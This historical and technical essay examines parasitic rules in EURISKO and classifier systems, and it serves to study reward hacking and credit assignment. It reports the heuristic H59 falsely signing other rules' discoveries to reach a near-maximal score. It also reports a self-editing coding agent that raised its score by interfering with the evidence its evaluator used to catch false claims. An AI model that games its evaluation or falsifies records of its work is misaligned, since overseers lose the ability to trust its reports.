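# Parasitic rules in EURISKO and learning classifier systems

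## How a learning program can reward a rule that does nothing useful

A rule-based program stores knowledge as separate rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". For example, a program that steers a small robot might contain the rule "if the left bumper touches a wall, turn right". In most such programs, a person writes every rule. A rule-based learning program also makes its own rules, usually by altering or combining existing ones, and must then test which of the new ones are useful.

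EURISKO and the classifier system are two early examples. Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976, developed it at Stanford University and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). Its rules, which he called heuristics, worked on subjects including war-game fleets, three-dimensional circuits and number theory, and some worked on other heuristics. In a classifier system, many rules, called classifiers, act in parallel and pass short coded messages to one another. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), by John Holland, explains how such a system can learn which classifiers are useful.

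EURISKO and Holland's classifier systems both kept a running score for each rule, because a program that makes its own rules makes many bad ones. When Lenat first applied standard programming operations to useful heuristics, the results were almost always useless and often worse than useless. A better notation increased the share of useful results, but the program still needed a way to separate good rules from bad ones. EURISKO's score, called Worth, runs from 0 to 1000, and the score in Holland's systems is called strength.

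### Credit assignment

A score helps only if it reflects what the rule contributed, and the program often has little evidence of that. Deciding how much each of many rules contributed to a result is called credit assignment, and the problem is older than either system. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 computer that improved at checkers with practice. The program explored the tree of possible moves, usually at least three moves deep and never more than twenty, and gave a value to the position at the end of each branch. It then passed these values back towards the current position, assuming that each side would pick its own best move. Each value was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, so the quality of play depended on the weights.

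A checkers program gets its clearest evidence about the weights at the end of a game, when it has won or lost. UT Austin's web page *Samuel's Checkers Program* points out that it is hard to determine which of the dozens of moves in the game deserve reward or punishment. For example, a win can follow both a good exchange on move 12 and a blunder on move 20 that the opponent overlooked.

Samuel used intermediate goals as a partial remedy. Capturing pieces usually helps a player win, so a lead in pieces is evidence of who is likely to win long before the game ends. He set the direction of that goal himself, and noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play to give its pieces away and learning could only make it better at that. The program also smoothed the changes to its weights, which, according to UT Austin, reduced the effect of unjust rewards and punishments. Smoothing works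 when these errors are random, because lucky and unlucky games offset each other, but it does nothing when the same item receives undeserved credit every time.

Holland cited Samuel's program as one of the earliest works to recognise the problem and restated it for rules. Some rules act early and achieve nothing visible, but are "setting the stage" for a later rule's obvious success. If the program rewards only the last rule before a success, the early ones never gain a score and eventually disappear. If it rewards every rule that acted, rules that contributed nothing gain as much as those that helped. Holland's own scheme, the bucket brigade, makes each active rule give part of its score to the rules whose messages let it act, so that credit travels backwards one step at a time.

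### One score with two jobs

The score influences which rule acts now. In Holland's scheme, when several rules fit the situation, each makes a bid that grows with its strength, and only the highest bidders act. For EURISKO, Lenat listed higher Worth as only one of several grounds for preferring a rule, along with a shorter running time and a more specific condition.

The score also influences which rules survive and which ones the program copies. Stewart Wilson notes in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995) that in many classifier systems, a rule's strength is both a prediction of its future payoff and its fitness for the genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm is a search method that copies high-scoring rules, recombines and mutates the copies, and replaces low-scoring rules with them. EURISKO had no fixed breeding procedure, but one of its heuristics recommended generalising any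 operator with a long record of successful use, and heuristics themselves counted as operators. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller and Drexler compared EURISKO with markets and biological ecosystems, and noted that a single number governed both a heuristic's share of processing resources and its survival.

A rule with an unearned score can therefore spread. Suppose a program holds ten rules and from time to time replaces the whole set, copying rules in proportion to their scores. Nine of the rules are useful. The tenth is useless, but it and its copies each score twice as much as a useful rule. The ratio of useless to useful rules then doubles at every replacement, rising from 1:9 to 16:9 after four replacements, when the useless rule fills nearly two thirds of the places. If the program replaces only a few rules at a time, the useless rule still spreads, but more slowly.

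The program produces variants of its rules and keeps the ones to which it gives high scores. A variant that happens to raise its own score is likely to be kept, whether or not it solved anything. This can happen without the rule aiming at a high score.

### Parasitic rules and the removal test

A parasitic rule is one that gains or keeps a high score even though removing it would not lower the system's performance. A removal test checks whether a high-scoring rule is parasitic by comparing the system's performance before and after the rule is deleted.

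Suppose the robot described earlier has ten rules that all act in every run. Nine steer, and the tenth switches on a lamp. The robot reaches its charging station in 80 runs out of 100. Each success brings 100 points, which the program divides equally among the ten rules, so each rule has 800 points after 100 runs. The robot still reaches the station 80 times if the lamp rule is deleted, but only 35 times if the rule that turns it away from walls is deleted. Both rules had the same score, so the scores couldn't show which one was useful.

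At first the lamp rule does almost no harm, taking up only some processor time and a place in memory. It does more harm when the program makes new rules. If the program chooses parents by score, it will use about a tenth of its attempts on new ways of switching on a lamp.

The removal test can also give the wrong answer, most simply when a rule is duplicated. If the program holds two copies of the wall rule, deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still acts. The test would mark both as parasitic, and a person who deleted both would cripple the robot. Deleting rules in pairs would expose the mistake, but ten rules make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Testing pairs would also fail if there were three copies, because one would still act.

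Classifier systems tend to produce backup rules, which raise a subtler difficulty. Holland described a default rule as a general rule that is often wrong but still better than no rule at all. More specific exception rules develop and outbid it where it errs. If the exceptions happen to cover every situation in the trial runs, deleting the default makes no difference until the robot meets a situation that no exception covers. The scores of the two rules also depend on each other. When the exception wins, the default keeps its bid and avoids a loss, so deleting the exception would lower the default's score.

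Deleting a rule to see whether performance drops can miss rules that the system needs only rarely. Suppose one rule deals with a blocked door, which the robot meets on average once in a thousand runs. In a test of 100 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the blocked door never appears. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Small contributions are also hard to detect because results vary by chance. A robot whose true success rate is 80 per cent will often score 76 or 84 in a hundred runs, so a test of that size can't reliably detect a rule that adds one success. And if the program goes on learning during the test, it may replace the deleted rule before anyone has measured the loss.

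Above all, the test needs a measure of performance that the rules themselves do not supply, such as whether the robot reaches the station or which fleet wins a simulated battle. But when EURISKO explored mathematics, as Miller and Drexler observed, heuristics judged what was interesting. Comparing the total Worth of its discoveries before and after a deletion would still rely on those judgments. Lenat also put the search for fleet designs at more than a thousand hours of processor time, which leaves little time to rerun the program without each heuristic in turn.

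### Three routes to unearned credit

A rule can gain unearned credit if it can alter the record of which rules produced which results. The weights in Samuel's checkers program could not do this because they were only numbers in a formula. EURISKO's heuristics could at first modify almost any part of the program, and one of them, H59, entered its own name as a discoverer of promising conjectures. In such a case, even a sound scoring procedure can assign credit wrongly because the record it uses is false.

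In some systems, a rule can be rewarded just for being present when other rules earn a reward. The lamp rule is rewarded this way. A classifier that happens to be active at the right moment might be too, since Holland's scheme divides a payoff from the environment equally among all the rules active when it arrives. The system correctly records that the rule was active but wrongly treats this as a contribution, so protecting the record from tampering would not fix the mistake.

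Finally, a rule can earn credit in some situations while doing harm in others. Suppose the robot has a rule "if something is in the way, turn left", which is right in most corridors and wrong in one. The robot succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and the rule causes 30 of those successes and 10 of the failures. Deleting it would lower the total to 60 successes, so it is not a parasite by the removal test. But a narrower rule that did not apply in the bad corridor would raise the total to 90. The original rule only partly fits the definition of a parasitic rule, because it earned its score in the good corridors but that score also lets it act in the bad one. If the robot met the bad corridor often enough, the same rule would do more harm than good and fit the definition fully.

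Researchers call such rules overgeneral. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs blamed them for the poor results of strength-based systems on some fairly simple tasks.

### Where the word "parasitic" comes from

In his 1983 account of H59, Lenat introduced the episode as one of two strange "bugs" and wrote of the "finessing" of EURISKO's evaluation mechanism, but he did not call the heuristic a parasite. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that the heuristic "performed no useful function" and had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". An entry in the LessWrong web forum's wiki compares some of EURISKO's heuristics to viruses.

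The biological label appears in Miller and Drexler's discussion of the case, under the heading "Parasitic loops". They described parasites as "systems that consume resources while returning nothing of value", and applied the description both to H59 and to the infinite loops that EURISKO fell into on long runs. Their definition differs slightly from the definition by removal because it counts the resources a parasite uses as well as its failure to help.

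Calling such a rule a "bug" implies that a programmer can find the mistake and repair it, while calling it a "parasite" implies that selection may well produce another after the first has gone. Lenat wrote "bug", but he also reported that this generic type of finessing was particularly difficult to prevent, which fits "parasite" better.

Holland himself used the word for classifier systems. In 1985 he described a rule that would "parasitize" another by sending it the message it needs, and so collect strength from it, without bringing about the situation in which the other rule can act. He expected this to fail usually, because the parasite gives up strength each time it acts and gets none back when the other rule cannot follow. He also mentioned a "more interesting case", in which the useful rule and the useless one are active at the same time, but left it out of his illustration.

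## How EURISKO recorded which heuristic deserved credit, 1976 to 1983

Before EURISKO, Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. In *AM* (1976), Lenat treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics. The program began with 243 heuristics and concepts from set theory, and eventually reached arithmetic. According to *Heuristic Rules* (1978), a chapter on AM's heuristics, they could suggest new tasks, create new concepts and fill in entries for existing ones. They could not produce new heuristics, so AM gained concepts while its methods stayed the same.

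Lenat later concluded that AM eventually failed because it opened up new fields but could not find the specialised heuristics they needed. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as one more field, and he expected this to be straightforward.

Having a program modify heuristics proved difficult because of how Lenat had written them. AM stored each mathematical concept as code in the programming language Lisp, which is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another sensible concept. But a heuristic was written as one large piece of Lisp, and small changes usually ruined it. For EURISKO, Lenat gave each concept or heuristic a record, called a unit, and divided the same information among dozens of small fields, called slots. A heuristic's slots included a quick test of whether it might apply, a stricter test, its actions, and the messages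 it printed. Each slot contained a short piece of code of a known kind, so the program could change one slot and usually get a rule that still made sense.

Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, used an example to show that a program also needs to know why a rule works before it edits the rule. Three rules for cleaning up chemical spills all recommend lime, one for sulphuric acid, one for acetic and one for hydrochloric. If the lime runs out, a program might replace "lime" with "lye" in all three. That works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only has to neutralise the acid. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, and lye does not. A program can tell these cases apart only if each rule records what the lime does.

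The same paper added two steps to AM's model of how theories form. The program should occasionally turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represents knowledge. The first step follows from Lenat's view of heuristics as "compiled hindsight", a phrase he used in *The Nature of Heuristics*. EURISKO stored heuristics as units, the same form it used for numbers and ship designs, so a heuristic that edited units could also edit other heuristics or itself.

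### Tasks and post-mortems

EURISKO ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of processor time. The middle loop chose a task within that topic, such as finding examples of a certain kind of number. The inner loop chose individual heuristics to carry out the task. Each loop selected something, executed it and then held a post-mortem on the result.

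Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. Every task came with reasons for doing it, which tended to go out of date. Before starting the top task, EURISKO therefore rechecked the task's reasons and adjusted its priority, which almost never rose. If the priority fell below that of the second task, EURISKO put the first one back in the list and checked the new top task. After choosing a task, it gathered the heuristics that might help and ran them within limits of time and memory. A post-mortem then recorded how many heuristics had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used. If the task had failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might remove the obstacle.

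Lenat stored the loops as units so that EURISKO could inspect and change them. Inspection helped the program notice, for example, when a supposedly quick test was taking longer than the strict one. Changing the loops was the original purpose, but it "always resulted in bugs".

### Worth, MyWorth and MyCreator

In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend an imaginary budget on spaceships. One unit he typed in, EnergyGun, described a type of weapon and had two scores, Worth and MyWorth, which both began at 500.

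Worth measured how useful energy guns were on ships. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a fleet could buy enough armour to make these guns harmless. Ships that relied on them kept losing, and Worth fell to 100. Johnson compared this process to natural selection. MyWorth measured how useful the unit EnergyGun had been to the program, based on factors such as the processor time it had wasted and the analogies EURISKO had built with it. EURISKO had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found little, so MyWorth fell to 400.

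The prefix "My" marked facts about a unit as a piece of data, as opposed to facts about the thing it described. In the EnergyGun unit, a slot called Creator would have held the name of the energy gun's inventor, whereas MyCreator held the name of the unit's maker, Lenat. For a unit that EURISKO had made, MyCreator held the name of the heuristic responsible, and another slot could point to the task during which that heuristic had acted. A later heuristic could then look for patterns in everything one creator had produced.

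EURISKO also generalised from the fall in EnergyGun's Worth. Energy guns could not hit anything at long range, so the program inferred that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good heuristic, although armour, rather than range, was the main cause of the losses.

EURISKO tested its explanations of why one fleet had beaten another. After a battle, it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then ran battles between them. When the results were circular, with fleet A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat.

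Lenat also intervened by hand after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding "those he understood and liked". A heuristic's high Worth could therefore reflect his opinion as well as battle results. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning the 1981 tournament and EURISKO 40 per cent.

### The run of 20 March 1981

*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) contains a printout of a run that began at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March 1981 and reached its 400th task. The printout survives in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame reports finding the program's source code there too (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*).

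Each task in the printout has a priority, the unit and slot to work on, one or more reasons, and a tag that begins with "CreditTo" and names one or more heuristics. Task 2, for example, was to find examples of perfect squares. It had a priority of 825 and the tag "CreditTo H7", because H7 is the rule to look for examples of any concept that has none. The task stalled because EURISKO had not yet tried squaring any numbers. In Task 3, tagged "CreditTo H10", EURISKO performed 200 squarings. It then resumed the search in Task 4, which had a priority of 412 and was again tagged "CreditTo H7", and found 200 perfect squares.

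At task 17, EURISKO turned to H1, a heuristic summarised as "Specialize a sometimes-useful action". If an action has produced at least one result of high Worth, but fewer than a fifth of its results have high Worth, H1 adds a task to create more specialised versions of that action. Heuristics count as actions, and H1 met its own condition, so task 18 was to specialise H1. That task was tagged "CreditTo H1".

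Two more heuristics, H3 and H5, then chose slots of H1 at random and added a task for each slot. Tasks 19 to 29, which included some follow-up work, produced five altered copies, H1-1 to H1-5. A sixth attempt failed because EURISKO could not find a meaningful way to specialise the slot. When EURISKO returned to H1 at task 137, the original and all five copies called for H1 to be specialised, and by task 217 there were 37 more copies. The table groups all 42 copies by the part of H1 that EURISKO changed.

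| Part of H1 that changed | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| Description or printed message | 15 |
| Worth | 7 |
| Conditions for acting | 5 |
| Conjecture that H1 records | 5 |
| List of H1's specialisations | 4 |
| Category to which H1 belongs | 3 |
| Code that adds a task and its credit tag | 3 |

More than a third of the copies differed from H1 only in their text. In one, the summary had lost the word "a". In another, the change affected only the verbosity setting needed for the program to print a message. Most of these copies behaved like H1 and received an equal share of attention. When EURISKO turned to H5 at task 340, the resulting conjectures were numbered from 8 to 49. This is consistent with the same proposal, to specialise H5, entering the agenda 42 times, once from H1 and 41 times from its copies. The printout ends soon after task 400, with 127 new units, 389 tasks waiting and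 almost no memory left.

EURISKO also applied H7 to itself. At task 73, it considered H7 and found no recorded applications of it, although at least ten earlier tasks bore H7's name. H7 then proposed task 74, which was to look for applications of H7, and the task was accurately tagged "CreditTo H7". The printout reports no result for task 74.

### How a heuristic's name got into the tag

H1's own code wrote the heuristic's name into the tag. The printout shows slightly different versions of this code because it lists a slot's new contents after each change. The code built a task from a priority, the unit to specialise, the slot to fill and the reason, then attached the word "CreditTo" and a fixed name, which in H1 was "H1". H5 instead read the current task's tag, added its own name to the front and attached the longer list to the new tasks, which is why so many of them carry the tag "CreditTo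 H5 H1".

When EURISKO copied H1, it evidently replaced the old name with the new one in the slots it did not otherwise change. Tasks added by H1-5, for instance, have H1-5 in their tags. In a slot that it altered, however, the name could stay the same or become something else. The change that produced H1-3 made the calculation of a conjecture's Worth use the score of H1-2. The printed code is a better guide to such changes than the one-line messages above it, which sometimes describe a different change. According to the message at task 21, for example, H1 became H1-1, but the code still contains H1 and instead requests a different type of specialisation.

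The program altered the code that adds tasks in three copies, H1-2, H1-11 and H1-14. All three ended up with another heuristic's name in the tag. H1-2 and H1-14 gave the credit for their tasks to H1, and H1-11 gave it to H1-2. The printout makes it possible to follow the last case to its end:

1. Task 153 created H1-11, whose code contained the tag "CreditTo H1-2".
2. At task 340, H1-11 was among the copies that proposed specialising H5.
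3. Its proposal became task 357, with the tag "CreditTo H1-2".
4. Task 382 carried out the proposal and created a new version of H5. Its tag named H3, which had picked the slot, and H1-2.

Neither tag names H1-11, which had started the work. The link between H1-11 and task 357 is an inference from the order of the numbered conjectures, but it agrees with the name in the code. Nothing in the printout suggests that anyone gained from this error, which came from a random change. The run was too short to show whether the error raised H1-2's score.

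### What a higher Worth bought

H1's code also contains an exact formula for the priority of the tasks it adds:

priority = (Worth of the unit to be specialised + Worth of H1) / 2

The numbers agree with it. At task 340, H5 had a Worth of 706 and H1 had 713. Their average is 709.5, and the task that H1 added has a priority of 709. H5 used a related formula, which also took in the priority of the task it was working on:

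priority = (priority of the current task + (Worth of the slot + Worth of H5) / 2) / 2

For a change to H1's English description, the current task had a priority of 705, the slot had a Worth of 300 and H5 had a Worth of 706. The formula gives 604, which is the priority of task 209.

Raising a heuristic's Worth moved its proposals up the agenda. If H1's Worth had been 999, its proposal to specialise H5 would have had a priority of 852, higher than that of any task in the printout.

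The printout gives some Worth scores but not the calculation that raised or lowered them. H1's Worth was 703 when it first proposed specialising itself, 705 by task 143, 707 by task 151 and 713 by task 200. Its score rose by ten points while its main products were copies of itself. Being named in a tag was apparently not enough to raise a heuristic's score, because the priorities of H7's later tasks still fit a Worth of 700 after it had generated dozens of tasks.

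New copies seem to have inherited their parent's Worth. Another heuristic, H4, added a follow-up task for each new unit. This task had a priority of 496 for the copy whose Worth had dropped to 291, and 707 for H1-42, whose Worth the program had not changed. Both priorities match the average of the copy's Worth and H4's Worth of 701, if H1-42 started with H1's full 713. If so, an untested copy could compete for time on the same terms as a heuristic with a long record.

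EURISKO could change the slot that held the score, which was called Worth. Over the whole run, it altered Worth in 19 new units, including copies of H1, H5 and several ordinary concepts. It lowered the value every time, so these changes could not have inflated a score. The program also created variants of the Worth slot. In two copies of H1, the code then stored a conjecture's score in one of these variants, where other heuristics that looked in Worth would not have found it.

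### H2, the rule against rubbish

EURISKO had a heuristic, H2, for dealing with heuristics that produced rubbish. Its summary was "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". Lenat displayed much of its code when he interrupted the run at task 118. H2 had a Worth of 700 but, unlike EnergyGun a few months later, no MyWorth or MyCreator slot.

H2 runs after a task that has created new units. It looks up each new unit's creditors, which are the heuristics that led to its creation. It then picks out any creditor that has at least a certain number of recorded applications, none of which produced a unit with recorded applications of its own. If such a creditor has a Worth of 175 or less, H2 deletes it and notes that its Worth has "fallen so low". This wording implies that H2 first lowers the creditor's Worth and deletes the creditor only when its Worth has dropped far enough. The editor abbreviated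 the part of the code that would show the size of each reduction.

Before deleting a unit, H2 applies every available hindsight rule to it, so that the program can learn from the failure. In one case Lenat described, EURISKO had generalised a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in its quick test. The new version passed that test much more often but passed the strict test no more often than before, so the change had only wasted time. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and others prohibited much more. EURISKO treated most of them as probably too sweeping, so it gave each one only a limited chance of being followed and kept detailed records. Two survived, one of them in modified form.

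H2 checks whether a heuristic's products led to anything, which is a better test than whether they have high scores. Some heuristics can still escape H2's printed condition. One product with one recorded application saves its creator, even if that application achieved nothing. A heuristic that copies itself could pass as soon as one copy made another. H2 never evaluates a heuristic with no recorded applications, such as H7 at task 73. The printout shows no sign that H2 deleted anything during the run, and the count of new units rose from 61 to 108 and then to 127.

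H2 also depends on the list of creditors. The printout does not show how a new unit got this list, but the obvious source is the tag on the task that created the unit. If the list did come from the tag, and the new version of H5 from task 382 had proved worthless, H2 would have examined H3 and H1-2 but not H1-11.

### A credit record that any heuristic could write

These documents suggest that EURISKO's record of credit was ordinary data that any heuristic could write. This is an inference from how the tags worked, since neither the printout nor the 1983 papers state it explicitly. The name in a tag was a constant in the heuristic's own code, which EURISKO could change like the contents of any other slot. When a change put the wrong name in the tag, the program accepted the task and passed the name on.

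For a few tasks after the interruption, Lenat had the program print much more detail, and these messages name each heuristic as it runs, along with the slot in use. The part of the program that ran the heuristics therefore had the name of the active one and could have written the tag itself. H1-11's tasks would then have carried the name H1-11, whatever its code contained.

Such a safeguard would have helped only if heuristics could not edit it. Lenat made this possible when he set aside a small protected part of the code. In the March run, a random change was enough to give one heuristic's credit to another. H59 took credit from other heuristics with a single line of code that added its own name to promising conjectures.

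## The heuristic that signed other rules' discoveries, 1981 to 1984, and what can be checked today

Lenat described H59 in a single paragraph of his 1983 paper, in a passage on heuretics, his name for the study of heuristics. H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, and its Worth quickly reached 999, one point below the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see why it deserved the score. By monitoring it closely, he found that H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high Worth.

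In EURISKO, a conjecture was a suggestion for the program to follow up. For instance, H1 produced the conjecture that narrower versions of an action might do better.

Lenat did not publish the calculation that turned discoveries into Worth, but a heuristic that signed only the best discoveries, including those of other heuristics, would score higher than an ordinary one whether the program used averages or totals. Suppose twenty ordinary heuristics each make ten conjectures, two with a Worth of 800 and eight with a Worth of 200. Each heuristic has an average of 320 and a total of 3,200. A heuristic that signed only the forty conjectures with a Worth of 800 would have an average of 800 and a total of 32,000.

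The Worth of a conjecture was not an independent measure either. The printout that Lenat (1981) made of the run of 20 March contains the code with which H1 scored its own conjectures:

Worth of conjecture = (nearness + (Worth of H1 + Worth of the action) / 2) / 2

Here "nearness" measures how close the action's share of good results is to one tenth. H1's Worth counted for a quarter of the score, so if it rose by 200 points for any reason, each of H1's conjectures would score 50 points more on the same evidence. A rule like H59 that picked out conjectures of high Worth would partly favor those produced by rules that already had high Worth.

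### Lenat's version and Johnson's

Johnson's magazine-style account of August 1984 ends with a slightly different version of the same episode. He wrote that Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising, and that the heuristic examined the pool of new concepts, found those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson did not mention the rule's number or the repair.

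Lenat wrote about conjectures and Johnson about concepts, but the two accounts are probably consistent. H1's code created a new unit for each conjecture, with slots for its English description and its Worth, so a conjecture was one of the program's concepts.

In the EnergyGun unit, the MyCreator slot held one name, but "one of the discoverers" implies a slot that could hold several. EURISKO allowed both kinds. H59 could have added its name to a list without removing the real discoverer's, but in a single-name slot it would have had to replace that name, and the heuristic that made the discovery would have lost its credit. Neither man reported what happened to the other heuristics' scores.

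They also differ on timing. Lenat's H59 acted when EURISKO made a conjecture, while Johnson's version searched through recently created concepts. A repair that checked rules at the moment of creation would therefore catch Lenat's version but miss Johnson's.

Both accounts describe a heuristic whose Worth was very high or rising although it had done no useful work, and a false record of who had discovered what. In both, a person rather than the program found the fault. The accounts are not independent, because Johnson interviewed Lenat and quoted nobody else on the program. His version is best read as Lenat telling the story a second time, paraphrased by a journalist.

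### Why a safeguard inside the program was not enough

Lenat found this type of cheating "particularly difficult to prevent" because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would have access to any safeguard he added.

A heuristic related to H2 could be added to find and delete rules that signed work they had not done, but it would be a unit with slots, like all the others. EURISKO could therefore narrow its condition until it never applied, lower its Worth or remove it. Random changes had already put the wrong names into credit tags in the March run, and a random change could disable this safeguard just as easily.

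Moving the check into the Lisp code beneath the heuristics would have helped less than expected, because EURISKO could modify Lisp code too. Lenat had given it units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect it ran in, and for about half of its own functions. In one experiment, it conjectured that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are identical, was a special case of the slower test EQUAL. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few were improvements.

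The same work led EURISKO to the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic objects, and then to overwriting data attached to atoms, which destroyed the environment the program was running in. Lenat wrote that once EURISKO had this ability, the damage was hard to prevent. He had the same difficulty with H59, although the overwriting did not involve credit.

Lenat finally settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This went against one of his design principles. He had wanted no separate class of rules about rules, since any heuristic could in principle apply to any concept, including another heuristic. EURISKO had begun to label some heuristics as metarules, partly because running them on other heuristics took longer, but that label, unlike the meta-level, imposed no restrictions.

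Lenat did not list what the protected code contained, which matters because H59, as he described it, altered data rather than code. If he had protected only the procedure that calculated Worth, H59 could have kept writing its name beside good conjectures, and the unaltered procedure would have kept rewarding it. Stopping H59 would also require protecting the record of discoverers.

One place to do this was PUT, the function that EURISKO's heuristics used to store a value in a slot. Lenat designed PUT to take an indication of what justified each new value, along with the value itself. A protected version could reject any new name in MyCreator that did not match the heuristic running when EURISKO made the unit. This would work only if heuristics had no other way to change the slot. It is unknown whether Lenat's meta-level did anything like this.

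EURISKO also kept other records that could have exposed a false signature. When a heuristic made a unit, the unit's MyTimeOfCreation slot was supposed to point to the task during which this happened. The post-mortem on each heuristic noted the units it had created. The program had also invented a slot, ThenConjectureRecord, that tracked how often a heuristic had run its conjecture-making code. A heuristic credited with forty conjectures but with no entry in that slot would have been an obvious suspect. But these records were slots too, so a cross-check would be reliable only if it included a record that the heuristic could not change.

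### A useless rule with an honest record

If the protection worked perfectly, no heuristic could sign a discovery unless it took part in making it, and H59 would earn nothing. Another rule could still earn credit by taking part without adding anything of value.

Several heuristics were usually involved in one piece of work. H4, for example, followed up each new unit by requesting instances of it, which was reasonable. But a heuristic could also follow up every new unit by merely rewording the text printed beside it, and the protected log would accurately record that the heuristic had acted each time.

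Such a rule would not reach 999 if the program also counted failures, because a rule that takes part in everything takes part in the bad conjectures too, and its record would be about average. It would have to be selective to do as well as H59, and the protection does not prevent that. For example, the rule "if a conjecture has a high Worth, add one more example to it" makes a real change every time it runs, but only to conjectures that have already done well.

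A better scheme would credit each heuristic only with the improvement it caused. If a conjecture had a Worth of 800 both before and after the extra example, the heuristic would get nothing. That would stop this rule from gaining undeserved credit, but it would give too little credit to heuristics whose work shows results only much later. It would also depend on Worth values that other heuristics helped to set. Later designers tried a different remedy, conserved money, which would make a useless participant pay for its place.

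So the protected code dealt well with forgery but did not address useless heuristics with accurate records. Lenat did not claim that it did. He described a repair for one type of "finessing" and reported no later attempt to find such heuristics.

Modern self-editing programs can face the same difficulty even when the evaluator is outside their editable code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a coding agent that rewrites its own code while a fixed outer process tests each version and decides which ones to develop further. In one experiment, they tried to reduce how often the agent falsely claimed to have used its tools. At least one version improved its score without fixing the fault. It could still edit part of what the evaluator read, and it interfered with the evidence needed to detect the false claims.

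In the war game Traveller, no heuristic could edit the measure of EURISKO's success, because the real tournament was played against human opponents. Its fleets won in 1981 and 1982. Even so, many of its discoveries were flaws in the game's rules. Under one rule, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 on board, so that after the first hit a ship still had 100 and could fight as before.

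Lenat called such discoveries loopholes rather than "genuine naval insights", but he was content with them because his aim was to win. By the removal test, the heuristic behind the 101 crew members would not be a parasite if the fleet fought worse without it, even though it would be useless to somebody designing real ships. The organisers responded by changing their rules. For instance, they prohibited the repair of damaged ships, because repair had made one of EURISKO's vessels valuable as a guarantee against defeat.

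### The morning inspection

Lenat was the other check on EURISKO. Each morning, after an overnight run of about 12 hours, he removed or rewarded heuristics by hand. Unlike the protected code, he could reject a heuristic that had broken no rule.

It was also slow. A simulated Traveller battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. At one review every 12 hours, a single machine could run 24 to 360 battles between reviews, and the 1,300 hours that Lenat reported for the fleet work would include a little over a hundred reviews. A rule that gained its score early in the evening could influence the agenda and serve as a model for other rules for the rest of the night.

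H59 was easy to notice because its score was almost the highest possible. A heuristic that signed only every fifth good conjecture might have settled at 740, among many respectable heuristics, and given nobody a reason to read its code. Lenat preferred heuristics he understood, but his failure to understand H59 made him more curious about it, and for a while he took its score as a sign that EURISKO had found something terrific.

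If Lenat removed useless heuristics every morning, the few cases he described are those that got far enough to be memorable. Nobody can tell from them how often EURISKO produced parasitic rules, or what would have happened to the program if he had stopped inspecting it for a month.

Lenat had designed EURISKO so that a user could request a change but never demand it. The request became a task with a very high priority, but another task could in principle come first. His authority over the program therefore came from outside its own procedures. When he wanted to look at H2 during the March run, he interrupted the underlying Lisp system and read the code there. This worked because Lisp, like the meta-level, was out of the heuristics' reach, at least until one of them damaged it.

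### A rule that condemned its own kind, and rules that triggered themselves

Lenat thought a second bug "even stranger" than H59. During what he called a daring but ill-advised experiment, a heuristic arose that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed EURISKO to eliminate them. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when EURISKO eliminated it as one of the first.

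This was luck, as Lenat acknowledged. Suppose a program has eleven machine-made heuristics, the number of valuable ones EURISKO found in mathematics, and deletes them in random order until the one giving the advice is gone. On average it will delete five others first, and at worst all ten. A rule that exempted itself, or one that a person had typed in, would have deleted every other machine-made heuristic.

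The self-deleting heuristic was harmful because the program acted on a sweeping judgment before testing it. It was not parasitic in the way H59 was, since Lenat did not report that it had a high score. EURISKO gave some other sweeping rules only a limited chance of being followed, and the same precaution would have helped here. The credit record may also be relevant, because the program would most naturally check MyCreator to tell machine-made heuristics from Lenat's. A false name in that slot could then save a heuristic from deletion or cause it to be deleted.

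Johnson mentioned a third fault just before the story of the cheating heuristic. Sometimes a "mutant" appeared that did little more than trigger itself again, which put the program in an endless loop. Such a heuristic consumes processor time even if it receives no credit, because its action recreates the condition that triggers it.

A loop of this kind is easy to construct. For example, a heuristic could add a task whenever a certain unit lacks examples. If the task fails and leaves a note that the unit still lacks examples, the note triggers the heuristic again. H1 came close to this in the March run when it proposed making specialised versions of itself, but the work produced new units and the agenda moved on to other subjects.

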